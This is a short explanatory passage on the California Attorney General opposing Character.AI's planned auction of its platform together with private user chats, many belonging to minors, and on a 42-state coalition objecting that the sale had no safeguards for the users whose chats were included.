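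Notices and crisis referrals don't address the sale of users' private chats. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) says the company planned to auction its platform on 1 December, together with private chats from more than 21 million American accounts. Minors had registered about 2.1 million of those accounts, so most belonged to people who had registered as adults. A buyer could learn from the chats who was lonely, what comforted them and what they were afraid of losing. The attorney general joined a coalition of 42 attorneys general who opposed the sale because it had no safeguards for the people whose chats were included.
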